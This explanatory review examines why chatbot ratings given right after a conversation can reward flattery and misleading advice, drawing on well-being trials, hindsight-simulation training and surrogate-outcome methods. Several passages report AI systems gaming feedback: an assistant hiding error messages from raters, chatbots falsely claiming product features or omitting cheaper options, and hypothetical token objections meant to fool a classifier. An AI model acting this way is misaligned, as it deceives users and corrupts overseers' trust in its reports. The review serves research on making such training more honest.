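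The researchers also combined ten questionnaires into a single measure of well-being. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared and both groups were roughly back where they had started, so the early measurement had made personal advice look worse than it turned out to be. Luettgau and colleagues also found no sign of hidden harm to a minority, since symptoms of anxiety or depression worsened for about 6 to 8% of people in every group.

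Giving the chatbot personal information about users raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved well-being at the follow-up, though not beyond the level of the hobby group.

These null results have limits. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how people would have fared without one. A filter also blocked harmful replies, although fewer than 1% of participants would have seen any. And advice can be useful without changing a general measure of well-being. For example, it may help someone write a better job application without making them happier three weeks later.

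### How ratings rise with familiarity

A rating can also change because the user has got used to the product. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship topics with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no prior information about them, another's had information from earlier sessions, and a third's had their survey answers. In all three groups, people rated the chatbot as slightly more useful and more competent with each session, and felt closer to it. Personalisation made no difference to any of these trends.

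In two of the three groups, but not the one whose chatbot used the survey, people also became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a file of facts seems more like a machine, which makes it less of a substitute for a person, but they did not test this. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the drop in comfort could also have come from spending a week thinking about difficult relationships. The groups did not differ in how much they regretted what they had shared or decided.

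People were not very good at noticing how much they disclosed. The number of personal details in the conversations rose faster in the group whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions, yet the groups gave similar answers when asked how much they had revealed. The difference in the counts was small and came from an exploratory analysis, but it fits the earlier evidence that people find losses of privacy hard to see.

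In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 users of AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, to talk to a chatbot with no special design once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants' perceptions of it moved closer to their perceptions of their own companions. A first-session rating may partly reflect how new a chatbot is, and a higher rating a few weeks later may reflect familiarity rather than a benefit the user has discovered.

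### Loneliness and time spent

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They report that participants were less lonely at the end but also socialised less. Both changes were tiny, with coefficients of −0.02 on scales of about four or five points. The study had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the changes.

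They did randomise the type of chatbot and the topic. For the same amount of daily use, people who spoke to ChatGPT by voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed. Those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. These results are hard to sum up as either harm or benefit.

The trial's more worrying findings are observational. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. Those who trusted it more also depended on it more, so a favourable opinion went with a worse outcome. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely or dependent people were at the start, but did not assign anyone to use ChatGPT heavily or to trust it. A breakup during the four weeks, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and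 more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to chatbots that play characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at first tended to keep doing so, and continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being. Through this continued use, each additional standard deviation of initial use was indirectly associated with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for between a quarter and a third of the link between their current use and their well-being.

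The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human contact, which may be right. But they measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as current chatbot use and well-being, so the data are equally consistent with people losing touch with friends first and then turning to Character.AI. Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment site, and those who were happier or used chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but only for differences they could model.

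The same paper cites several studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness or made users feel heard. Chatbots could relieve loneliness in the short term and also slowly reduce human contact, perhaps in different people. It is not yet clear which effect matters more, because the average effects are too small and the long-term evidence depends too much on who chooses to use chatbots.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

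Working speed, unlike loneliness, can be measured without relying on people's own reports. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared perceived and measured speed in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

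These programmers had already been slowed down when they gave their estimates, yet they thought they had worked faster. Timing their work revealed the error, but asking them again a month later probably would not have, because they would have had no new information.

METR's February 2026 update, *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, suggests that the slowdown has not lasted. Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR also considered the estimates unreliable because many programmers avoided submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. AI systems have also improved a great deal since. The 2025 result is still evidence of how badly people can misjudge the effect of AI on their own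 work, but not of how much AI helps them now.

Learners may misjudge the effect as well. Denton and colleagues warn that AI can create "a false sense of competence" when it covers a gap in skill that the user needs to close. Other students feel uneasy about their use. Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck in a Spiral*, interviewed 19 computing students in the United States, more than half of whom used AI at least daily. One said that even asking for an example problem felt like having everything done for them. Others described regret or compared their use to an addiction, but often continued. A company that counted their frequent use as approval would have missed these misgivings. But Hamilton and colleagues did not test what the students had learned, so the study does not establish that guilt is a more reliable guide to AI's effect on learning than confidence is.

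### The missing second rating

None of these studies asked users to rate the same conversation again, on the same scale, after there had been time for its consequences to appear. Participants in the three-week trial gave many ratings, but each was for a new conversation. The Character.AI users answered questions about their lives in surveys a year apart, but did not reassess particular chats.

Luettgau and colleagues came closest to measuring whether users change their minds. Immediately after the conversation, their participants answered questions such as whether they intended to follow the advice and would recommend the chatbot. Two to three weeks later, they said whether the advice had made them feel better. Because the questions differed, the answers cannot show how many people changed their minds or in which direction. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' browser extension for re-rating conversations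 is one way to collect that data.

The trials can therefore show that a chatbot with higher ratings sometimes has slightly worse effects, but not whether its users would come to regret those ratings. Someone who enjoys their friends' company a little less after three weeks of flattery from a chatbot may never connect the two, and might rate the same conversations just as highly again.

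## Showing raters simulated consequences before they judge

Researchers can collect a second rating of the same conversation without waiting weeks if they can reveal the outcome immediately. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected such pairs of ratings from 200 people who had used a shopping chatbot. They also used this idea to build a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. An AI model simulates what happens after a user acts on the chatbot's advice, and the rater sees the simulated outcome before judging the conversation. The final version of the paper appeared in July 2026 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

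### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters with incomplete information can do more damage than careless ones, for reasons Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in an earlier theoretical paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and the user judges its work from a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. The user marks the assistant down if the log shows that an installation failed, but if the log shows nothing, the user has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation. A user who rarely suspects hiding will prefer the silent log, so the assistant learns during training to hide its errors.

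Write G for the true value of what the assistant did, and G_obs for the value a rater would infer from what they can see. Ordinary RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so it learns G_obs and treats it as G. A rater can be wrong in either direction:

Overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

Underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues compare the assistant that looks best to raters with the one that is truly best. "Deceptive inflation" means that the best-looking assistant leads raters to overestimate its work more, and so gets higher ratings. "Overjustification" means that it leads raters to underestimate its work less, but in a way that makes the work worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, which informs the supervisor but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

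They prove that if neither assistant is best by the other's standard, the best-looking one must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and it holds even with unlimited ratings.

Developers could instead estimate what raters believe and correct for it. In four small simulated tests, this correction led to the best behaviour in three cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. But developers would need to know raters' beliefs, and even then the data would leave some questions unanswered. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so no number of ratings can show how much the user would mind the missing messages.

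The raters Lang and colleagues describe cannot see what the AI did, whereas a shopper can read a whole conversation with a chatbot and still not know how the purchase will turn out. In both cases, the rating depends on a belief that the AI can influence.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a user has finished talking to a shopping chatbot and is about to decide. Write z for the user's state of mind and s for the facts, such as which screens have 8K resolution. EU(s, z) is the expected utility, or benefit, when a user in state of mind z acts and the facts are s. Liang and colleagues define two ways of averaging it:

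Foresight value = the sum over s of b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

Hindsight value = the sum over s of P(s) × EU(s, z)

Here b(s | z) is the probability the user gives to each possible set of facts after the conversation. P(s) is the probability given by a world model, an AI model that predicts outcomes. Developers can keep the conversation from influencing the world model by leaving it out of the model's prompt. The chatbot's words affect both values by changing what the user does, but they also raise the foresight value if they make the user too optimistic.

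In the shopping tests, a purchase that meets the user's requirement scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. An unsuitable purchase scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Suppose a user needs an 8K screen. Screen A costs $900 but lacks 8K. Screens B and C both have it, and B costs $1,000 and C costs $1,250. Buying C scores 1,000 / 1,250, or 0.8. If the user is 95% sure that the chatbot is right, and expects a score of 1 if it is and −1 if it isn't, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, whatever the chatbot claims.

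| Chatbot's claim | Purchase | Foresight value | Hindsight value, if the world model is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C have 8K | B | 0.90 | 1 |
| Only C has 8K | C | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| A has 8K | A | 0.90 | −1 |

An immediate rating based on foresight would not distinguish between these replies, and it would favour the lie if the shop had no 8K screen at all. In that case, a truthful chatbot sends the user away with a value of 0, while a false claim about A still produces a foresight value of 0.90. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would prefer the false claim about 71% of the time, compared with about 27% if they knew the outcome.

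### From a conversation to a training signal

The method has five steps:

1. A user with a fixed requirement talks to the chatbot, which can see a table of product features that the user cannot.
2. The user buys one of three products or leaves without buying.
3. The world model simulates the outcome, for example whether the product has the required feature.
4. A rater considers the conversations and outcomes from two shops and picks the one with the better service.
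5. Developers train the chatbot on these choices.

For the last step, Liang and colleagues tried two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) follows the usual RLHF procedure, in which a reward model scores the chatbot's new replies, and limits how much each update can change the chatbot.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) scores replies without a separate reward model. A reply's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become since training began, multiplied by a constant. DPO then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to raise the preferred reply's score above the rejected one's. Lang and colleagues show that their result about raters who see only part of what happened also applies to DPO, so switching to DPO does not avoid the problem.

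With "partial hindsight", raters see only part of the outcome, such as whether the product they bought has the feature they needed. With "oracle hindsight", they see all of it, including what they could have bought instead. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, but a chatbot can still mislead raters by omission.

Liang and colleagues report such a failure. A user wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The user bought it, which resulted in a score of about 0.81. The dishwasher did what the user needed, so learning the outcome would not have revealed that they could have saved $180.

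### Tests with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. The chatbots were small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, released by Meta in 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the rater and the world model. Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,200 separate scenarios for testing. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

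| Training | Satisfaction | True utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 | 1.46 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Chatbots trained on immediate ratings left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing, yet satisfaction was close to its maximum. Utility fell further with PPO than with DPO. One likely reason is that PPO lets the chatbot try new replies during training, which gives it more chances to find ones that please customers without helping them. In the restaurant and course tests, immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility.

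*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study of the shopping task, measured how the chatbots' claims had changed. The researchers varied the information Llama-3-8B had about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training on immediate ratings |
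|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Training did not make these estimated beliefs much less accurate, so it seems to have weakened the link between what the model could work out and what it told customers. Better knowledge of the products would probably not have fixed that.

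### Two ratings from 200 people

The main evidence from real people is an online experiment with 200 Americans. Liang and colleagues gave each participant a product to shop for and a feature it must have, then randomly assigned them to a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on either immediate ratings or partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature or the price, and then bought something or left. After rating the chatbot from 1 to 5, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

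| | Immediate-rating training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots. Once people knew the outcome, ratings of the first chatbot fell by more than a point, while ratings of the second hardly changed. Each person rated the same conversation twice on the same scale, which none of the trials that followed chatbot users over weeks or months had asked participants to do.

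The experiment shows that people change their ratings when they learn that a chatbot misled them, and that training on simulated outcomes can reduce how often this happens. It is weaker evidence of how strongly people would feel about their own purchases, because the researchers assigned the requirements, nobody spent their own money, and participants typically finished in under five minutes. The outcome they learned was also a plain fact, so they did not have to work out whether the chatbot was to blame. The hindsight-trained chatbot was still far from reliable, with a regret rate of nearly one in four.

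### Effects on truthfulness in other tasks

Liang and colleagues then gave the chatbots tests unrelated to shopping. In one test, HaluEval, a model judges whether a text contains made-up information. The table gives the share of correct answers from Llama-3-8B, which had trained only on shopping conversations.

| Type of text | Before training | After immediate ratings | After hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
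| Answers to questions | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| Summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |

Hindsight training also raised scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses a true answer over a common falsehood, while training on immediate ratings lowered them. The hindsight-trained model scored slightly above GPT-4 on a test of judgement about how organisations use personal data.

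Training on shopping conversations surprisingly affected these tests, but on HaluEval hindsight training improved on the untrained model by only one to four percentage points. Much of the difference between the two methods arose because training on immediate ratings made the model worse. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so none of the versions was good at the task. The results suggest that rewarding false claims in one setting can make a model less truthful elsewhere, but they are weaker evidence that hindsight training produces a generally honest assistant.

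### Whether errors in the world model matter

Simulated outcomes can be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that these errors do not recreate the original problem because they do not depend on what the chatbot tells the user. The chatbot can make a customer believe that a screen has 8K resolution, but it cannot influence a world model that never sees the conversation, so it has "no incentive to distort" the prediction.

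The argument works for random errors. Suppose the world model gets a screen's resolution wrong 20% of the time. If the chatbot sells someone a screen without 8K, the average simulated outcome is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. Honestly sending the customer away scores 0, which is still higher. The errors shrink the difference between good and bad advice but don't reverse it unless the world model is wrong more than half the time.

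Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the world model always treats screen A as 8K, selling A to someone who needs 8K scores 1, and training will favour that sale. The chatbot can exploit the error without changing the world model's prediction, by steering users towards choices that the world model already overrates. Training can find those choices because users' decisions are an input to the simulation. An assistant that gives medical advice could learn to recommend a useless treatment if the simulated patients who take it always recover.

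The risk is greater if the assistant serves as its own world model, since it may make the same mistake when giving advice and when predicting the result. Liang and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B and PPO. True utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the larger model simulated outcomes and −0.71 with immediate ratings, so even a weak world model removed most of the harm. However, a table of product features determined each outcome, which left much less room for shared misconceptions than in medicine or relationships.

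The rater still reads the conversation, so the chatbot's charm may affect the rating even when the outcome is known. The formulas also treat the user's preferences as fixed. A chatbot that persuades someone to care less about resolution could earn a good hindsight rating for a screen they would once have returned. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues call this kind of change a distorted value judgement, and simulating the purchase would not reveal it.

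A good outcome also doesn't prove that the advice was honest. Suppose a screen's resolution is unspecified but has a 70% chance of being 8K, and a sale scores 1 if the screen is 8K and −1 if it isn't. A chatbot that confidently claims 8K makes the sale, for an average score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. One that admits it doesn't know may lose the sale and score 0. Hindsight ratings therefore favour false confidence, though the customer might have preferred to decide whether to take the risk. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) identifies a related gap in training AI agents. Methods that learn only from results ignore whether the agent expected success, expected failure or was unsure, so they cannot distinguish good judgement from luck.

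### How well a model can stand in for users

Almost all the training feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B rather than people. To check the model's feedback, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model chose the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its decisions about what to buy matched people's 95% of the time. The agreement on shops is encouraging, but with so few scenarios the true rate could be as low as about 70%. A majority vote also hides disagreement, which matters more for personal advice than for product features such as screen resolution.

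Later work suggests that the match may not extend to open-ended conversation. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then compared them in a study with 283 people. When an ordinary language model had played the user, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. This rose to 58% when the simulated user was a model trained on what real people had typed to chatbots.

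Role-playing models tend to be too cooperative and predictable, while real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) likewise found that models built to imitate users do so better than assistants told to play the part, and that assistants perform worse when the simulated user is more realistic. Using a larger role-playing model did not help in Suh and colleagues' experiment. Assistants trained with the two kinds of simulated user differed most in creative writing and did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding, where answers are usually right or wrong.

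A simulation can be useful without being realistic. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), an agent trained in a simulated office scored 64.7 on tasks involving two apps, while one trained with the real software scored 60.8. The simulation gave more informative feedback, such as a notice that a meeting clashed with lunch. These tasks also had a definite right answer, like choosing an 8K screen. Hindsight simulation therefore seems most promising for practical advice that someone can check, such as whether a product works with a given phone or a course covers a given subject.

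Training simulated users on real conversations would make them more lifelike, but developers still would not learn what happened to the real users afterwards. The records that Suh and colleagues used end when the user stops typing. A model can learn from them how someone asks for advice about a divorce, but not how the advice worked out a year later, unless the person came back and mentioned it.

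### Slow harms and harms nobody has recognised

In the shopping experiment, one fact was enough to settle whether the advice was good. For slow harms, the rater may need to see a very long future. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far unseen consequences can distort the comparison between two replies. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the benefit at any step varies by at most 1, then the limit is:

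γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, this limit falls from 9 when the rater sees no later steps to about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. It falls much more slowly if each step is a day and γ is 0.999, so that a harm a year away still counts for about 70% of its full weight. The limit then starts at 999 and is still 969 after a month, so seeing 30 days of consequences would reduce the possible error by only 3%. The theorem also assumes that the consequences shown are accurate, so it does not help with a simulation that is long but inaccurate.

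Simulating consequences accurately is hard because researchers know little about how particular replies affect people over months. Denton and colleagues point out that evidence about long-term effects usually arrives after developers have built the model. Some of the harms they discuss appear only across many users, so simulating the consequences for one user would not reveal them. For example, if AI leads writers towards the same ideas, each may be pleased with their own story while the stories become more alike.

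A simulator trained on past records will also tend to repeat what people believed when they wrote those records. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. A world model trained on their accounts would simulate a programmer who finished early, and a rater who saw that outcome would approve. The same applies to any harm that people have felt but not yet traced to its cause. For example, the records might describe tiredness and late-night app use without connecting them.

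A capable model might still predict an unrecognised harm by analogy, as someone who knew about slot machines could have worried about infinite scroll before anyone had studied it. But without records of the harm, developers could not tell a good prediction from an invented one. A world model could also overpredict harm. If it had been trained on exaggerated news coverage, it might predict that every hour on Instagram leaves a teenager depressed, and raters would then penalise harmless replies. To find out which simulated futures are realistic, developers would need later judgements from real users, such as those Gebreegziabher and colleagues' browser extension collects, and measurements that do not depend on users noticing the harm.

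## Asking users again later and predicting their answers

Developers can wait for the real outcome instead of simulating it, then ask the user to rate the conversation again. They could train a reward model on the later ratings, use them to correct the immediate ratings of similar conversations, or learn from them which early signs predict regret. Chatbot researchers have only begun to collect the pairs of immediate and later ratings that this requires.

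### A browser extension that asks twice

Gebreegziabher and colleagues' browser extension, BITE, works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model checks whether each conversation fits one of nine topics, including homework, shopping, travel and relationships. If it does, a pop-up asks the user to rate the conversation from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness. The extension ignores all other conversations.

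The extension then checks the emails the user opens in Gmail. If an email is on the same topic as the conversation and shares enough words with it, a second pop-up shows the original exchange and asks the user whether it influenced what they did and how they would rate it now. A matching email is only a rough sign that something has happened, and doesn't prove that the user took the advice.

The extension protects privacy by storing its record of visited sites, page titles and times on the user's own computer. At the second rating, it shows the period since the first rating and asks whether the user will share the relevant browsing from that period. Users make a new choice each time. Three of the eight people who tested it wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. Even with these protections, software has to read a user's email to know when to ask, which is more access than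 most chatbot companies have now.

The test lasted two weeks. The extension recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Nearly every measure worsened, but only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time. One participant said the repeated questions had made them notice how often the chatbot affirmed them, so the surveys themselves may have caused some of the decline.

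Other changes of mind had better grounds. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their ratings after reading several papers on the subject.

Two days is long enough to discover mistakes of this kind, but much too short for most effects on a career or a marriage to appear. The design also makes conversations about such matters hard to follow up, because a decision to stop speaking to a friend usually produces no email, unlike a holiday booking. Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, and relationships were rare. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings, so nobody yet knows how much such data would improve one.

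### What two 2026 papers ask developers to measure

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every provider should offer at least one optional mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term well-being. Users who choose this mode could agree to follow-up questions days or weeks later. Developers would at first use the answers only to evaluate the assistant, and would train it on them only after checking that the questions measure something real.

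The questions would cover regret, clarity and progress towards the user's goals. For larger studies, the paper recommends established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. The specific questions seem more promising for training, since general well-being hardly changed in the trial where people followed GPT-4o's personal advice, and platforms have had the same problem measuring general satisfaction.

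One of the paper's examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to detect this, at increasing cost:

- Score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective.
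- Train a "value model" to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out.
- Compare whole conversations by what happened afterwards, and prefer those that ended in less regret.

Using a value model or scoring behaviours takes less work than collecting later outcomes, but developers still need those outcomes to train the model and to find out whether the scored behaviours help anyone.

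Denton and colleagues want developers to track four areas of life: thinking and skills, relationships, emotional health, and sense of identity and control. For each, they list effects on individuals and on society. They ask for training objectives that state whose welfare counts, over what period and by whose values, but do not supply one. Follow-up surveys would suit some of their concerns, such as emotional dependence, better than others, such as a loss of variety in ideas across society.

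Critics might say that such follow-ups are unreliable and invite surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, but reply that companies already affect people's lives by optimising for engagement, and nobody audits this. They would collect minimal data and let users opt in. This is a reasonable response to the privacy concern, but relying on opt-in makes the follow-ups less reliable, because people who volunteer may differ from people who don't.

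### An invented follow-up survey

Suppose that 80% of users approve of an assistant's advice conversations on the day. After 30 days, the company asks 500 of these users again. Only 200 answer, and 55% of them still approve. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance from sample to sample, is:

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.035

That is about 3.5 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 62%. But the interval treats the 200 as a random sample of the 500. If unhappy users tend to leave and ignore the company's messages, the silent 300 might approve at only 40%. The true figure would then be:

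(200 × 0.55 + 300 × 0.40) / 500 = 0.46

This 46% lies outside the interval, and as with raters who share a bias, more answers of the same kind would not help.

The survey could also understate approval, since people with a complaint may be more likely to answer. The true approval rate could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the users who didn't answer approved, to 82%, if all of them did. Without some assumption about those users, the survey does not even show that approval fell.

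The company can do better by choosing some of the users who didn't answer at random and paying them to answer. It also has everyone's first rating, so it can check whether the people who answered were happier from the start.

### Subtracting the gap from the reward

If the true figure is 46%, approval has fallen by 0.34 since the day of the conversation. A developer could correct the reward accordingly:

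Corrected reward = predicted immediate approval − estimated gap for that type of conversation

An advice reply with a predicted approval of 0.80 would then score 0.46. This correction alone would not change what the assistant learns to say, because subtracting 0.34 from the score of every advice reply leaves the replies in the same order. The types have to distinguish between ways the assistant could respond. Suppose that the assistant mainly agreed with the user's plan in two-thirds of these conversations and questioned it in the rest.

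| What the assistant did | Approval on the day | Approval after 30 days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 85% | 39% | 0.46 |
| Questioned | 70% | 60% | 0.10 |
| All advice conversations | 80% | 46% | 0.34 |

For a new prompt, the reward model might predict an approval of 0.88 for an agreeing reply and 0.74 for a questioning one. The corrected rewards would be 0.42 and 0.64, so training would favour the questioning reply.

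The agreement may not have caused the larger gap. Perhaps people with weak plans pressed harder for approval and got it, and would have been disappointed later whatever the assistant said. To rule this out, the company would have to randomly assign which kind of reply each user receives.

The correction also penalises agreement with good plans, because it applies an average to every case. An assistant under strong optimisation could learn to add a token objection, so that the developer's classifier counts the reply as questioning while the user still takes it as an endorsement. The previously measured gap would then no longer apply, and the developer would need new follow-ups with users to discover this.

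### Predicting a late outcome from early measurements

Thirty days is still early for many harms. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a cancer trial would take years to show who survives. They often use the size of the tumour as a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that helps predict a late outcome they cannot wait for. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction:

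1. In old data that include both the early measurements and the late outcome, fit a model that predicts the outcome.
2. In a new experiment, give some people the new treatment and record the same early measurements for everyone.
3. Predict each person's late outcome with the model, and compare the average predictions for people with and without the treatment.

The prediction is the surrogate index:

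Surrogate index = expected late outcome, given a person's early measurements and background

Estimated long-term effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it

For a chatbot, the treatment would be a new version. Suppose that in old records, satisfaction after a year rises by 0.2 points for each point of same-day approval and by 0.6 points for each point of one-week approval. A new version raises same-day approval by 5 points but lowers one-week approval by 4. The predicted effect on satisfaction after a year is 0.2 × 5 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.4 points, so the developer has a reason to reject the new version even though users like it better at first.

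Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. A randomised trial had followed participants for nine years and found that the programme raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points over that time. Without using this result, the researchers fitted an index on data from three other places and applied it to the first 18 months of records from Riverside.

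The index gave an effect of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average gain of those 18 months would last gave 11.7, which was too high because much of the gain later faded. With only three months of records, the index gave 1.1 points. Even this successful test needed 18 months of early data, which is longer than many versions of a chatbot stay in use.

Online platforms also predict long-term results from short tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from the platforms. The experts agreed that early and late effects are usually in the same direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

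Cases like Facebook's quality checks, where the early result was the opposite of the later one, are therefore exceptions. But they are more common when a company changes the quality of its content, and flattery seems to be that kind of change. The late outcomes were mostly business measures such as return visits, so the 95% figure is weak evidence about whether early approval predicts well-being.

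### How a new kind of harm breaks the prediction

The surrogate index depends on three assumptions:

- **Fair comparison.** Chance decides who gets the new system, or the researchers have measured everything relevant that decides it.
- **Surrogacy.** Once researchers know a person's early measurements and background, knowing which system the person used tells them nothing more about the late outcome. The system must not affect that outcome by any other route.
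- **Comparability.** The early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way for users of the new system as they did in the old data.

A company can meet the first condition by assigning versions at random. But to check surrogacy in the new experiment, it must wait for the late outcomes, which it was trying to avoid.

Athey and colleagues illustrate a failure with online advertising. If a company's old advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often bought something. A clickbait advertisement gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index that uses only clicks would overestimate its sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's site to the index would probably reduce the error.

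An AI developer could make the same mistake with a harm that earlier systems did not cause. Suppose the developer fits an index on records of an assistant that mostly answered questions, then applies the index to an assistant that plans people's weeks and writes their messages. Over a year, some users lose the confidence to decide things alone. They approve of the help on the day and a week later because it is good.

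This harm affects the late outcome in a way that the early measurements miss, so surrogacy fails. Comparability fails too, because satisfied users in the old records mostly kept their confidence. The index predicts a better outcome the more the new assistant pleases people in its first week. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy fails and the late outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size.

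Asking users about their confidence after a week might catch the problem, but only if someone has already thought of it. The index would also be more likely to fail in training than in ordinary testing, because reinforcement learning would automatically search for ways to raise the early measures without improving the later outcome. One expert told Sigerson and colleagues how a team might do this itself, by discovering that engagement after seven days predicts engagement after 60 and then sending everyone a notification every seven days. Engagement at seven days would rise, but it would no longer predict engagement at 60.

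The workshop's experts concluded that an index works well only for changes similar to those it was built on, and that companies need at least a few long experiments to check it. They preferred to build the index from past experiments rather than ordinary user records. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, methods using ordinary records often gave biased estimates, and some got the direction of the effect wrong.

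### How much a follow-up can find in time

Many follow-ups depend on users having noticed the harm. Suppose half of the people affected recognise it within three years, and that those who haven't yet recognised it do so at a constant rate. The share who have recognised it after t years is:

1 − 2^(−t/3)

| Time of follow-up | Share of affected users who have recognised the harm |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 2% |
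| 6 months | 11% |
| 1 year | 21% |
| 3 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 90% |

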